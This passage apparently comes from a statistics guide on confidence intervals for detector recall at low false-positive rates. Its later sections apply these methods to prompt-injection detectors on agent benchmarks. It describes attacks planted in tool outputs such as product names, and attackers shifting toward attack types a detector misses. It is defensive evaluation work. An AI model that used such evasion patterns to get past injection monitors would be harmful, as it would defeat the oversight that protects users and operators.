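Platt and colleagues used the BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated) interval, which shifts the two percentiles that bound the middle 95% to allow for bias and skew. Zhou and Qin (2003), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Sensitivity at a Fixed Level of Specificity*, found that this interval can still be badly wrong in small samples, especially when recall is high.

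They borrowed the Agresti-Coull trick of adding two successes and two failures. Simply applying it at the estimated threshold gave poor coverage, because the variance still left out the error in the threshold. Their BTII interval therefore puts the extra counts inside the bootstrap. In each resample, it calculates

adjusted recall = (attacks flagged + 1.92) / (m + 3.84)

The interval is the mean of these adjusted recalls, plus or minus 1.96 times their standard deviation. For each setting in the table, Zhou and Qin simulated 5,000 datasets from beta distributions and counted how often each 95% interval contained the true recall:

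| True recall | FPR | Attacks and benign inputs | BCa coverage | BTII coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 20% | 20 of each | 93.5% | 94.4% |
| 93% | 20% | 20 of each | 71.3% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 10% | 20 of each | 62.5% | 84.0% |
| 95% | 10% | 50 of each | 86.2% | 95.9% |

BTII was also narrower on average in all four settings. Its 84.0% coverage is still well short of 95%, and Zhou and Qin concede that the interval is unsatisfactory when recall is 95% or more and the samples are small.

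They also applied the methods to a study of skin examinations, with 21 melanoma patients and 51 people with benign lesions. The estimated recall at an FPR of 10% was 71%. The BCa interval was the single point 100%, which excludes the estimate. BTII gave 28.5% to 93.4%, so 72 patients were too few to estimate recall precisely. On data from 60 patients with head injuries, where the estimate was 63.4%, the two methods nearly agreed, with 41.5% to 82.9% for BCa and 42.9% to 83.6% for BTII.

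*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea of adding counts to the evaluation of language models. It tests a bootstrap that adds one or two successes and the same number of failures, as a remedy for low coverage when a small sample gives a high proportion. Its simulations use simple proportions, so they correspond to the case of a frozen threshold.

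### Later intervals

In *A better confidence interval for the sensitivity at a fixed level*, Shan (2017) proposed two intervals that use a different variance estimate and reported that they generally did better than BTII in extensive simulations.

Another approach is to smooth the scores first. Rufibach (2011), in *A smooth ROC curve estimator based on log-concave density estimates*, assumes that the logarithm of each density is concave, which is true of the normal, logistic and many other single-peaked distributions. His bootstrap intervals were shorter on average than Zhou and Qin's and kept their coverage. But the assumption is risky for attack scores. If a detector detects most attacks easily and the rest not at all, as the split detector does, the scores form two groups and their log density is not concave.

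It is also possible to do without both densities and resampling. Parakati, in a master's thesis, tests each candidate value r for the recall by asking whether any threshold c fits both samples well enough. The misfit of a threshold is

misfit = (share of attacks above c − r)² / [r(1 − r)/m] + (share of benign inputs above c − f)² / [f(1 − f)/n]

The interval contains every r for which some threshold has a misfit of no more than 3.84, the 95% point of the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. The interval was conservative in simulations and sometimes very wide. On 30 cancerous and 23 healthy tissue samples, it put recall at an FPR of 20% between 9% and 87%. A variant that uses a weighted average of two estimated thresholds gave 31% to 83% on the same samples. In most of the simulations, the variant performed about as well as BTII.

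Huang, Parakati and colleagues (2023) extended the Wilson interval to estimated thresholds. They also worked out an exact bootstrap, which calculates the probability of each outcome instead of drawing random resamples. This is possible because the threshold in any resample is one of the observed scores.

*Estimating Specificity at Controlled Sensitivity, or Vice Versa*, the guide to a free CRAN package for these methods, works through the reverse problem, fixing recall at 95% and estimating specificity. With 100 simulated scores from each class, the estimated specificity is 30%, and nearly two-thirds of the variance of that estimate comes from estimating the threshold.

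| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Estimate ± 1.96 standard errors | 14.9% to 45.1% |
| Middle 95% of the bootstrap | 15.0% to 45.0% |
| Score interval | 17.4% to 46.6% |
| BTII, exact bootstrap version | 16.5% to 45.6% |

The true specificity for these simulated distributions is 26%, which all four intervals contain. An approximation that needs only the variance comes close to the score interval. Dividing 0.3 × 0.7 by the total variance gives an effective sample size of 35, and the Wilson formula with that size gives 17.5% to 46.5%.

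The same calculation for the bell-curve detector gives an effective sample size of about 100. When the threshold is estimated from 1,000 benign inputs, 500 attacks measure recall at a 1% FPR about as precisely as 100 attacks would with a known threshold. The resulting Wilson interval is 22% to 40%.

### When few benign scores lie above the threshold

The bootstrap can only reuse scores that the test contains, which is a serious limitation when the threshold depends on the few highest benign scores. Suppose the target FPR is 0.1% and there are 1,000 benign inputs, so the threshold is just above the second-highest benign score. In about 80% of resamples, the new threshold is just above one of the three highest observed benign scores. The interval for recall therefore depends almost entirely on how many attacks score above each of those three inputs. If one of them is unusual, the interval's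 limits could change by tens of percentage points.

The bootstrap also never produces a threshold much above the highest observed benign score. But in 37% of tests with 1,000 benign inputs, no input scores above the true threshold for an FPR of 0.1%, so the true threshold could be far higher than any threshold from the resamples. The interval's lower limit for recall is then too high. More resamples don't help with either problem, because they reuse the same few scores.

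### Evidence at false-positive rates of 1% and below

Zhou and Qin's simulations used FPRs of 10% and 20% (specificities of 90% and 80%) and at most 50 benign inputs, and Parakati copied their settings. Security tests use much lower FPRs but have more data. At an FPR of 10%, about five of 50 benign inputs are above the threshold. At an FPR of 1%, about six of the 585 benign outputs in Liu's AgentDojo set are. Because these counts are similar, the simulations are more relevant to security tests in this respect than you would expect from their FPRs.

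A bigger difference is the slope of the ROC curve at the chosen FPR. It was at most 1.6 in Zhou and Qin's simulations with normal scores, compared with 13 for the bell-curve detector at an FPR of 1% and 52 at 0.1%. Errors in the threshold therefore had much less effect on recall than they can have in a security test, so the good coverage in the simulations may not carry over to one.

Biometrics research comes closer in scale. *Measures, Uncertainties, and Significance Test in Operational ROC Analysis* applies the two-sample bootstrap to fingerprint matching, with tens or hundreds of thousands of scores. In *Further Studies of Bootstrap Variability for ROC Analysis on Large Datasets*, Wu, Martin and Kacker studied how much the confidence limits for recall at a specified FPR vary between bootstrap runs. This variability determines how many resamples to use, but a stable interval can still miss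 the true recall.

If benign scores are continuous and independent, the true FPR of a threshold set at a given order statistic follows a beta distribution exactly, whatever the target FPR. *FARE* (2026), a method for catching image services that secretly replace the generator they had certified, uses this distribution to describe its thresholds. With 10,000 calibration scores and a target of 0.1%, the true FPR lies between 0.048% and 0.171% for 95% of calibration sets. For the bell-curve detector, this range corresponds to recalls from about 7% to 13%, not counting the uncertainty from the sample of attacks.

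*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), a paper on text that language models have memorised, proves that the beta distribution can remain exact over a range of FPRs even when some scores are tied. In its example with 5,000 control scores, that range contains the whole 95% interval.

General-purpose inequalities are much less useful. *MEMSAD* (2026), which detects poisoned entries in the memory of AI agents, bounds the probability that a measured FPR differs from the ideal threshold's true FPR by more than a given amount. It correctly distinguishes between the error from testing on 1,000 benign inputs and the error from setting the threshold on 200 calibration inputs. For a difference of one percentage point, however, the calibration term alone is about 2, which makes the bound uninformative, since a probability cannot exceed 1. Under that formula, reducing the term to 0.05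 would require nearly 300,000 calibration inputs. *MEMSAD* instead reports a Clopper-Pearson interval of 0% to 0.4% for the frozen threshold's FPR.

Exact limits for the threshold also give a conservative interval for recall. With 1,000 benign inputs, the true threshold for an FPR of 1% lies between the 19th-highest and the 4th-highest benign score with more than 97.5% confidence. A tester can calculate a lower Clopper-Pearson limit for recall at the higher of these scores and an upper limit at the lower one, each with a 1.25% risk of error. The total risk of error is then at most 5%, whatever the shape of the score distributions.

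This safety makes the interval wider. For the bell-curve detector with 500 attacks, it would typically run from about 16% to 45%, instead of the 21% to 39% given by the two-part variance. At an FPR of 0.1% with 10,000 benign inputs, it would run from about 4% to 18%. With only 1,000 benign inputs, the true threshold for 0.1% may well be above every observed benign score, so the lower limit for recall is zero. If the risk is divided the same way, the tester would need at least 4,380 benign inputs to get a lower limit above zero.

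## Confidence bands, summary areas and comparisons between detectors

A confidence interval for recall at an FPR of 1% applies only at that FPR. Readers of a published ROC curve look at the whole curve, and authors often shade a band around it to show its sampling error. These bands come in two kinds that look the same on a graph.

A **pointwise band** joins separate 95% intervals for recall, one at each FPR. It is valid at a single FPR that the reader chose before seeing the data. A **simultaneous band** contains the entire true curve in 95% of tests, so it is valid at any FPR, including one the reader picks because the detector seems to do unusually well there.

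Pointwise bands are too narrow to serve as simultaneous ones. If a curve had 100 independent points, each with a 95% interval, all 100 intervals would contain their true values in only 0.6% of tests (0.95^100). Neighbouring thresholds on a real curve flag mostly the same inputs, so the points are far from independent and the true figure is higher, but still below 95%. Macskassy, Provost and Rosset, in *ROC Confidence Bands*, call joining pointwise intervals into a band a mistake. The software by Robin and colleagues can draw such a band from intervals at evenly spaced specificities. This is harmless if the caption labels the band as pointwise and the reader has one FPR in mind.

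### Averaging several curves

Testers sometimes have several ROC curves for one detector, from cross-validation or bootstrap resamples. Pooling the inputs into one large test gives an average curve but no measure of variation, so Fawcett describes two other methods.

Vertical averaging takes the recall of each curve at a fixed FPR and puts an interval around the mean. Threshold averaging takes the FPR and recall of each curve at a fixed threshold and averages them separately, so each point gets a horizontal interval as well as a vertical one. The two methods correspond to the two meanings of "recall at 1% FPR". Vertical averaging suits a leaderboard, while threshold averaging suits an operator, who can set a threshold but not an FPR. Threshold averaging doesn't work across different kinds of detector, because a score of 0.7 may mean something quite different for each.

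Both methods give pointwise intervals. Macskassy and Provost, in *Confidence Bands for ROC Curves*, tested bands formed by joining such intervals. They trained a decision tree to tell two types of forest apart and built 95% bands from a test set of 12,500 inputs. They then sampled 1,000 new test sets of the same size and counted how many of the new curves lay entirely inside each band.

| Band | Fresh curves entirely inside |
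|---|---|
| Kolmogorov rectangles | 97.0% |
| Fixed-width | 95.6% |
| Working-Hotelling, simultaneous (assumes normal scores) | 86.6% |
| Vertical averaging, joined up | 28.5% to 43.5% |
| Threshold averaging, joined up | 0.2% to 42.2% |
| Working-Hotelling, pointwise | 7.6% |

The ranges come from different assumptions about how the averaged values vary. Macskassy and Provost attribute the worst results partly to their own crude way of joining the intervals, since their threshold-averaging band ignored the horizontal intervals. They used one dataset and one classifier. With 625 inputs instead of 12,500, even the best band contained only 62% of the fresh curves.

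### Fixed-width bands

The statistician Gregory Campbell proposed the two most successful bands in 1994. To build the fixed-width band, the tester draws 1,000 bootstrap resamples and finds the greatest distance between each resampled curve and the original, measured along a fixed diagonal direction. The tester then takes the 95th percentile of these distances and shifts the original curve by that amount, once up and to the left and once down and to the right, to form the edges of the band.

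Macskassy and Provost had checked the bands against curves from new samples, which have sampling error of their own. With Rosset, they then simulated scores from known distributions so they could check 90% bands against the true curve. The fixed-width band was the best of the three they tried. It usually contained the true curve about 90% of the time, but did worse in very small samples and for some weak detectors.

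They then tested it on ten real datasets, multiplying the width by √2 to allow for the error in the fresh curves. On nine of the datasets, the 90% bands contained 85% to 87% of fresh curves on average. On the tenth, where only about 4% of inputs belonged to the rarer class, the band often contained none of the fresh curves. Macskassy and colleagues suggest that the small number of rare examples may be the cause. They warn against extending their results to such data, which would include a security test with few attacks.

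They also found the band much too wide at both ends of the curve, because its width has to suit the middle. An operator with a low FPR limit needs the band to be narrow at the left end.

### A uniform limit on the FPR

Campbell's other band shows this problem more starkly. It relies on a result by Kolmogorov about how far a measured distribution can stray from the true one. With n benign inputs, there is a 95% chance that the measured FPR is within

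1.36 / √n

of the true FPR at every threshold at once. The same holds for recall, with the number of attacks in place of n. The two limits together form a rectangle around each point of the ROC curve, and the outer corners of the rectangles trace the band. Because the two samples are independent, both limits hold together in about 90% of tests (0.95²). The band contains the true curve more often than that, since a point can leave its own rectangle and still fall inside the band.

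With 10,000 benign inputs, the uniform limits lie up to 1.36 percentage points either side of the measured FPR. If the detector flags ten of those inputs, its measured FPR is 0.1%, and the uniform limits are 0% and 1.46%. Someone who had fixed the threshold in advance could instead use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is 0.05% to 0.18%. Narrowing the uniform limits to 0.1 points either side would take about 1.85 million benign inputs, and with a measured FPR of 0.1%, the true FPR could still be anywhere from 0% to 0.2%.

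The uniform limit is so wide because it has the same width at every FPR. With 10,000 inputs, the standard error at an FPR of 50% is 0.5 points, so a limit of 1.36 points is reasonable. At an FPR of 0.1%, the standard error is only 0.03 points.

For low FPRs, it is better to choose a few FPRs before the test than to cover the whole curve. If the tester chooses three, such as 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and calculates each interval at 98.3% confidence instead of 95%, all three intervals will contain their true values in at least 95% of tests. In the usual normal formula, this replaces 1.96 with 2.39, which makes the intervals 22% wider. Covering 100 FPRs this way would make them 78% wider, which is more than necessary because the points are strongly correlated.

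### Precision-recall curves and average precision

Once the prevalence is fixed, every point on a ROC curve converts to a point on the precision-recall curve, so a band around one curve converts to a band around the other. The invented detector, tested on 1,000 attacks and 10,000 benign inputs, had a recall of 90% and an FPR of 1%. The uniform limits are 85.7% to 94.3% for recall and 0% to 2.36% for the FPR. At one attack in 1,000 inputs, precision could therefore be anywhere from 3.5% to 100%, compared with 6.9% to 9.9% for the interval at that single threshold.

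A single interval for the area under the curve is more manageable. Boyd, Eng and Page (2013), in *Area Under the Precision-Recall Curve*, compared several ways to calculate one. They found that the bootstrap and cross-validation, which both take a lot of computing, gave intervals that contained the true area too seldom in small samples. Two simple formulas did well. One is the Wald formula with the area in place of the proportion and the number of positives as the sample size. The other does the same on the log-odds scale, which keeps the limits between 0 and 1:

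ln[AP / (1 − AP)] ± 1.96 / √[attacks × AP × (1 − AP)]

For an AP of 0.80 measured on 500 attacks, this gives 0.76 to 0.83.

Neither formula includes the number of benign inputs, so neither is suitable for an AP re-weighted to a low prevalence. Suppose the split detector, which scores 80% of attacks above every benign input, has an AP of 0.80 at a prevalence of one attack in 1,000 inputs, and the test used 500 attacks and 1,000 benign inputs. Each benign input then has 499.5 times the weight of an attack. If one benign input had scored above every attack, the AP would have been about 0.21. The stratified bootstrap at least resamples the benign inputs, but it cannot produce an unusual input that the test didn't contain.

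### An interval for AUC

The usual interval for AUC comes from a method by DeLong and colleagues. For each attack, the tester calculates the share of benign inputs that it outscores, and for each benign input, the share of attacks that outscore it, with ties counting half. Both sets of shares average to the AUC, and their variances give its sampling error:

variance = variance of the attacks' shares / attacks + variance of the benign inputs' shares / benign inputs

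In the test with five attacks and five benign inputs, the attacks' shares are 1, 1, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4. Their variance is 0.062, and the benign inputs' shares happen to have the same variance. The variance of the AUC is therefore 0.062/5 + 0.062/5 = 0.0248, and the standard error is 0.16. The interval around the AUC of 0.78 runs from 0.47 to 1.09. It includes 0.5, the AUC of random guessing. Its upper limit is above 1, which is a sign that ten inputs are too few for the normal approximation.

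With 500 attacks and 1,000 benign inputs, the AUC interval becomes narrow. For the bell-curve detector, which has an AUC of 0.90, it runs from 0.884 to 0.916, while the interval for recall at a 1% FPR runs from 21% to 39% in the same test. AUC is an average over every pair of one attack and one benign input, so it hardly depends on the ten benign inputs that set the threshold for a 1% FPR. The split detector also has an AUC of 0.90, with an interval of 0.879 to 0.921. The two AUC intervals are nearly the same, but at a 1% FPR the bell-curve detector catches 30% of attacks and the split detector catches 80%.

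Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, report AUC and recall at a 1% FPR for a commercial detector of AI-generated images and video that they helped build. They give a DeLong interval for AUC on all of their primary benchmarks but no interval for recall. They deserve credit for publishing the recalls, because some are poor. On 814 video clips that had circulated online, the AUC was 0.822, with an interval of 0.791 to 0.848, and the recall at a 1% FPR was 23.6%.

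That recall is the less certain of the two figures. It corresponds to about 91 of the 385 fake clips, which gives a Wilson interval of 20% to 28%. This interval accounts only for sampling error in the fake clips. With 429 real clips, a 1% FPR allows four false positives, which gives a Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.3% to 2.4% for the FPR. An interval for recall at a true FPR of 1% would also have to account for this uncertainty in the FPR.

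AUC also puts two of their benchmarks in the wrong order for anyone who needs a low FPR. On images altered slightly to fool detectors, the AUC was 0.894 (0.887 to 0.900). On a large set of face swaps, many of them compressed or shrunk, it was 0.872 (0.870 to 0.873). The intervals don't overlap, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. At a 1% FPR, however, recall was 43.6% on the first benchmark and 53.2% on the second.

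### Two detectors on the same inputs

A test can separate two detectors even when their 95% intervals overlap, though readers often conclude that it cannot. This is true even when the detectors are measured in two separate tests. If both estimates have the same standard error, the intervals overlap until the estimates are about 3.9 standard errors apart, but the 95% interval for the *difference* excludes zero once they are about 2.8 apart.

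Running both detectors on the same inputs also reduces the variance of the difference between their recalls. Some attacks are hard for every detector, so a sample with many hard attacks lowers both recalls and has less effect on the difference. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two recalls' variances minus twice their covariance.

Robin and colleagues smoothed the ROC curve of their neurological score in several ways and compared each result with the original. One method lowered the AUC by 5.1 points, with a p-value of 0.0006. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real difference. Another method lowered the AUC by 1.5 points, with a p-value of 0.0000006. The smaller difference had the lower p-value because the second method's AUC varied more closely with the original AUC from sample to sample.

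The paired bootstrap takes this into account without a formula for the covariance. It works like the stratified bootstrap for a single detector's recall, with thresholds recomputed in every resample, except that each resampled input keeps its scores from both detectors. The tester subtracts one recall from the other in each resample, and the middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

The tester can also divide the observed difference by the standard deviation of the resampled differences to get an approximate z-score, and from that a p-value. The same procedure works for AUC or partial AUC.

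Qin, Hsu and Zhou (2005), in *New Confidence Intervals for the Difference between Two Sensitivities at a Fixed* Level of Specificity, start from an older formula. Let R₁ and R₂ be the two recalls at an FPR of f, s₁ and s₂ the slopes of the ROC curves there, m the number of attacks and n the number of benign inputs. Each detector has the two-part variance from the previous section, and the covariance has two parts as well:

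covariance = (share of attacks both flag − R₁R₂) / m + s₁s₂ × (share of benign inputs both flag − f²) / n

Because the slopes are hard to estimate, they propose three bootstrap intervals instead. For two detectors tested on the same inputs, they recommend a version of the BCa interval. In simulations with correlated normal scores, 50 attacks, 50 benign inputs and an FPR of 10%, it was about a fifth narrower than the older formula's interval and contained the true difference more often (96.9% of the time, compared with 93.3%). In every simulation, though, the true difference was zero, the FPR was 10% or 20%, and neither class had more than 50 inputs.

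Qin and colleagues also compared skin examinations with and without a magnifying instrument, using data that Stolz and colleagues published in 1994 on 21 melanoma patients and 51 people with benign lesions. At an FPR of 10%, the BCa interval for the difference in recall was −26 to +26 points. They conclude that the instrument has no significant advantage, but the data are also compatible with a very large advantage or disadvantage. At an FPR of 5%, the interval from the older formula was −100 to +100 points, the full range of possible differences.

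### A worked comparison

Suppose an operator is thinking of replacing an old detector with a new one and runs both on the same 500 attacks at an FPR of 1%.

| | Old detector flags | Old detector misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New detector flags | 310 | 40 | 350 |
| New detector misses | 15 | 135 | 150 |
| Total | 325 | 175 | 500 |

The new detector's recall is 70%, with an interval of about 66% to 74%, and the old one's is 65%, with an interval of about 61% to 69%. The intervals overlap. The 310 attacks that both catch and the 135 that both miss contribute nothing to the difference of 5 points, which comes entirely from the 55 on which they disagree. If the thresholds are known, its variance is

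[55/500 − (25/500)²] / 500 = 0.000215

so the standard error is 1.5 points.

The thresholds are in fact estimated from benign inputs, so the operator also has to add the error from estimating them. If both ROC curves have a slope of 5 at this FPR and the detectors share 40% of their false positives, this adds 0.00003 to the variance with 10,000 benign inputs and 0.0003 with 1,000.

| Calculation | 95% interval for the difference in recall |
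|---|---|
| As if each detector had its own 500 attacks, thresholds known | −0.8 to 10.8 points |
| Paired, thresholds known | 2.1 to 7.9 points |
| Paired, thresholds from 10,000 benign inputs | 1.9 to 8.1 points |
| Paired, thresholds from 1,000 benign inputs | 0.6 to 9.4 points |

Pairing turns an inconclusive result into good evidence for the new detector. The result also depends on the slope. If the slope were 13, as it is for the bell-curve detector, the interval with 1,000 benign inputs would be −4 to 14 points, and the result would be inconclusive even with pairing.

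All this requires both detectors' scores for each input, which published papers seldom provide. Miyachi and Uys took their competitors' results from other papers, so they could not run paired tests against them. They claim parity when a competitor's published AUC lies inside their own interval and an advantage when it lies below. This treats the published figure as exact, although it also has sampling error. They had every score for their own system, which combines several models. On about 97,000 images, the combination had an AUC of 0.934 and its best component 0.922, a difference of 39 standard errors in a paired DeLong test.

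### Many detectors or many false-positive rates

Fifteen detectors make 105 pairs to compare. If all the detectors were equally good, about five of these comparisons would still look significant at the 5% level.

The **Bonferroni correction** divides the permitted risk of error, here 0.05, by the number of comparisons. The new detector's 5-point lead, with thresholds from 10,000 benign inputs, has a p-value of 0.0014. That is convincing if the operator planned only this comparison. It also passes as one of ten comparisons, where the limit is 0.005, but fails as one of 105, where the limit is about 0.0005. Holm's method is less strict and gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/105, the next with 0.05/104, and so on, stopping at the first that fails.

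Both methods are valid no matter how the comparisons are related, but they are stricter than necessary when the results are strongly correlated, as they are when every detector screens the same inputs. The bootstrap can account for this correlation. In each resample, the tester calculates how far every difference has moved from its original value, in standard errors, and records the largest movement. The 95th percentile of these maxima then replaces 1.96 in all the intervals. At very low FPRs, this approach has the same weakness as any bootstrap that depends on a few benign scores.

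Trying many FPRs calls for the same correction, unless the tester names one as the main comparison beforehand. Robin and colleagues compared a neurological score with a blood protein as predictors of a bad outcome. They had decided in advance that they needed a low FPR, and in that region the two predictors were practically equal (p = 0.8). In the high-recall region, the neurological score was clearly better (p = 0.005). Someone who tried both regions and reported only the second could have published a significant difference in a part of the curve that doctors did not plan to use. Robin and colleagues' software leaves any correction for multiple tests to the user.

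A correction also doesn't remove the upward bias in the winning detector's score. Testing that detector on a fresh set of attacks and benign inputs would give a less biased score.

### Error bars for language-model evaluations

Researchers who evaluate language models have begun to discuss the same problems. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as a sample from a larger population and recommends reporting a standard error with every average score. He also recommends using clustered standard errors when questions come in related groups and analysing paired differences when two models answer the same questions.

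The advice on pairing and clustering applies directly to detectors. The basic formula is for an average of independent scores, so it applies to recall and FPR at a frozen threshold, but not to recall at a fixed FPR, where the threshold is also an estimate. In that case, the formula would give the bell-curve detector the naive interval of 4 points either side instead of 9.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object to the normal approximation itself, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies in large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, they show that the approximation makes error bars too narrow on small benchmarks, and they recommend Bayesian and other small-sample intervals instead.

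For detectors, a few hundred inputs would be far too few to justify the normal approximation. A test with 10,000 benign inputs is large for language-model evaluation, but at an FPR of 0.1% it yields only ten false positives, and the approximation is poor for a count that small.

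## Test data that differ from what the detector will meet

A confidence interval describes sampling error in the population that was tested. In Liu's study, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA at an FPR of 1%, with a 95% interval of 93.1% to 96.1%. At the same FPR it caught 2.1% of the injections in AgentDojo, with an interval of 0.0% to 4.4%. Both intervals may be right for their own benchmarks, but an operator who saw only the BIPIA result and screened outputs like AgentDojo's would overestimate the share of injections caught by more than 90 percentage points.

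In live use, the benign inputs may differ in kind from those in the test set, the attacks may come in different proportions, and attackers may adapt to the detector. Collecting more test data of the same kind narrows the confidence interval but does not reduce the errors these differences introduce into the estimates.

### Fifteen detectors on three benchmarks

Liu tested whether benchmark scores predict how a detector behaves inside an agent. He took the most downloaded prompt-injection classifiers from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and added newer ones built for agents. He used data from AgentDojo and from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service for a shop and an airline. Replaying τ-bench's correct tool calls gave 1,533 benign outputs. τ-bench contains no attacks, so he created 584 injected outputs by planting instructions from a separate collection, InjecAgent, in product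 names, which a seller on a real marketplace could write.

He first labelled an output as injected if it contained the attack's exact text. AgentDojo re-wraps long text when it formats an output, so this method labelled every output carrying one common attack as benign. A detector that caught those attacks would have appeared to raise false alarms. He fixed this by comparing each output with the clean output of the same call.

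The table shows eight of the fifteen detectors. The FPRs are for clean tool outputs at the default threshold, and the recalls are at an FPR of 1% on each benchmark.

| Detector | FPR, AgentDojo | FPR, τ-bench | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
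| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 93.1% | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% |

Detectors that flagged many clean outputs on one agent benchmark tended to do so on the other. Kendall's rank correlation between the two FPR rankings was 0.67, so about five out of six pairs of detectors came in the same order on both. False-positive rates on ordinary prose did not predict those on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% and 66.9% of the tool outputs on the two benchmarks.

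Recall carried over much less well between benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks, 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench, and 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo. With only fifteen detectors, unrelated rankings would give a correlation between about −0.38 and 0.38 in 95% of cases. None of the three correlations can therefore be distinguished from zero, but 0.28 and 0.31 are also compatible with a moderate relationship.

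Sampling error also accounts for some of the disagreement. On AgentDojo, a Llama model that Liu prompted to act as a judge caught 55.3% of injections. The interval was wide, from 26.6% to 75.2%, because a few high-scoring benign outputs determined the model's threshold. Reversals as large as those of Prismor and Sheltron are harder to attribute to chance.

### What the detectors had trained on

PIGuard's developers published its training data, so Liu searched it for text from the benchmarks. The data contained 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, such as emails and tables, some with attacks and some without. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half, and the 95.1% was measured on the test half. Liu found 65 of the 75 text attacks from the training half and none from the test half. PIGuard had therefore trained on attacks from the same source as the test attacks, planted in the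 same kinds of document, but had not memorised the test attacks themselves.

PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts instead of text inside tool outputs. On τ-bench, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool outputs containing an attack it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. Liu concludes that the form of the training inputs matters more than the wording of the attacks. However, nine attacks are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from training on the wording.

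Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, fits Liu's explanation. He searched five public datasets from its training set and found no benchmark attacks, but the datasets did contain tool outputs and documents with planted instructions. Only Horizon-Labs and one other detector had enough public data to audit, so the explanation is plausible but hardly tested. The searches could also detect only exact copies, so they would have missed paraphrases.

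Liu states several other limits. Both agent benchmarks are simulations, and real tool outputs are messier. Format alone can matter a lot. Removing the field names from AgentDojo's outputs cut PIGuard's FPR from 20.0% to 6.7% with almost no change in recall. Liu chose where to plant the attacks in τ-bench, and another choice might have favoured other detectors. He could not include closed commercial products. He also set each 1% threshold on the same benign outputs he used for the test, which overstates every detector's performance. He expects the relative results that held on both agent benchmarks to carry over, but not the exact rates.

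### One threshold on other benign inputs

Liu set a new threshold for each benchmark, but an operator may have to use one threshold for everything. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set thresholds for three detectors at an FPR of 1% on 399 ordinary benign prompts, then measured the FPR on other benign inputs without changing the thresholds.

| Detector | Prompts used to set the threshold | Emails and tables | Benign prompts from a jailbreak collection | Harmless prompts containing typical attack words |
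|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 1.0% | 39.7% | 1.3% | 46.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 1.0% | 14.5% | 16.6% | 19.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 1.0% | 2.7% | 19.6% | 13.0% |

An FPR of 1% on 399 prompts is four false positives, which gives a Clopper-Pearson interval of about 0.3% to 2.6%. Sampling error in the threshold is therefore far too small to explain most of the results in the table. The last column is a deliberately hard test, but many agents do read emails and tables.

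The FPR can also turn out lower than intended. Biswas prompted a language model to act as a judge. At its frozen threshold, it flagged only 0.1% of the emails and tables and missed 80.5% of one group of planted instructions. Its AUC on that group was 0.909, so a lower threshold would have caught more attacks at an acceptable FPR.

Resetting the threshold did not help ProtectAI v2. At the frozen threshold, it missed 69.3% of attacks in the same group and flagged 39.7% of benign documents. Resetting the threshold for an FPR of 1% on those documents raised the miss rate to 99.3%. A new threshold can correct the FPR, but it can't make a detector rank attacks above benign inputs.

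### Recall is an average over attack types

Recall on a mixed set of attacks is a weighted average:

recall = Σ (share of attacks of each type × recall on that type)

Suppose a test contains 100 attacks of each of ten types, and the detector catches every attack of nine types and none of the tenth. It flags 900 of the 1,000 attacks, so its recall is 90%, with an interval of about 88% to 92%. If the missed type grows to half of live attacks, recall falls to 50%, and if attackers switch to it entirely, recall falls to 0%. The detector has not changed in either case, and the interval was correct for the mix of attacks in the test.

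Attackers can cause this just by noticing which attacks succeed and sending more of them, even if they don't know how the detector works.

Reporting recall for each type exposes the problem. Epoch AI did this by separating plain machine-written passages from imitations of an author's style. In Liu's results on BIPIA, the hardest type to detect was an instruction to do an unrelated but harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these at an FPR of 1%, the next best detector caught 39%, and no other caught more than 20%. Sheltron caught 87% of the instructions that altered the answer to the user's own question, but only 16% of one type of attack on code.

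In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) compared detectors by attack type at matched false-positive rates. One detector was his own probe, a simple classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input.

| Detector | FPR | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Injections in documents | Attempts to extract a password |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100.0% |
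| Fomin's probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| Fomin's probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |

An average over the four attack types would depend on how many attacks of each type the tester collected. At an FPR of 3.0%, Llama Guard would score higher than the probe if most of the attacks were harmful requests, but lower if most were of any one of the other three types.

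The recall on the worst type doesn't depend on the mix. A detector that catches at least 54% of every tested type catches at least 54% of any mixture of them, so worst-type recall is useful to an operator who can't predict the mix. It doesn't cover types missing from the test, and it is fair only if the detector is supposed to catch every type on the list. For example, a detector for prompt injection should not be penalized for ignoring direct requests for harmful information.

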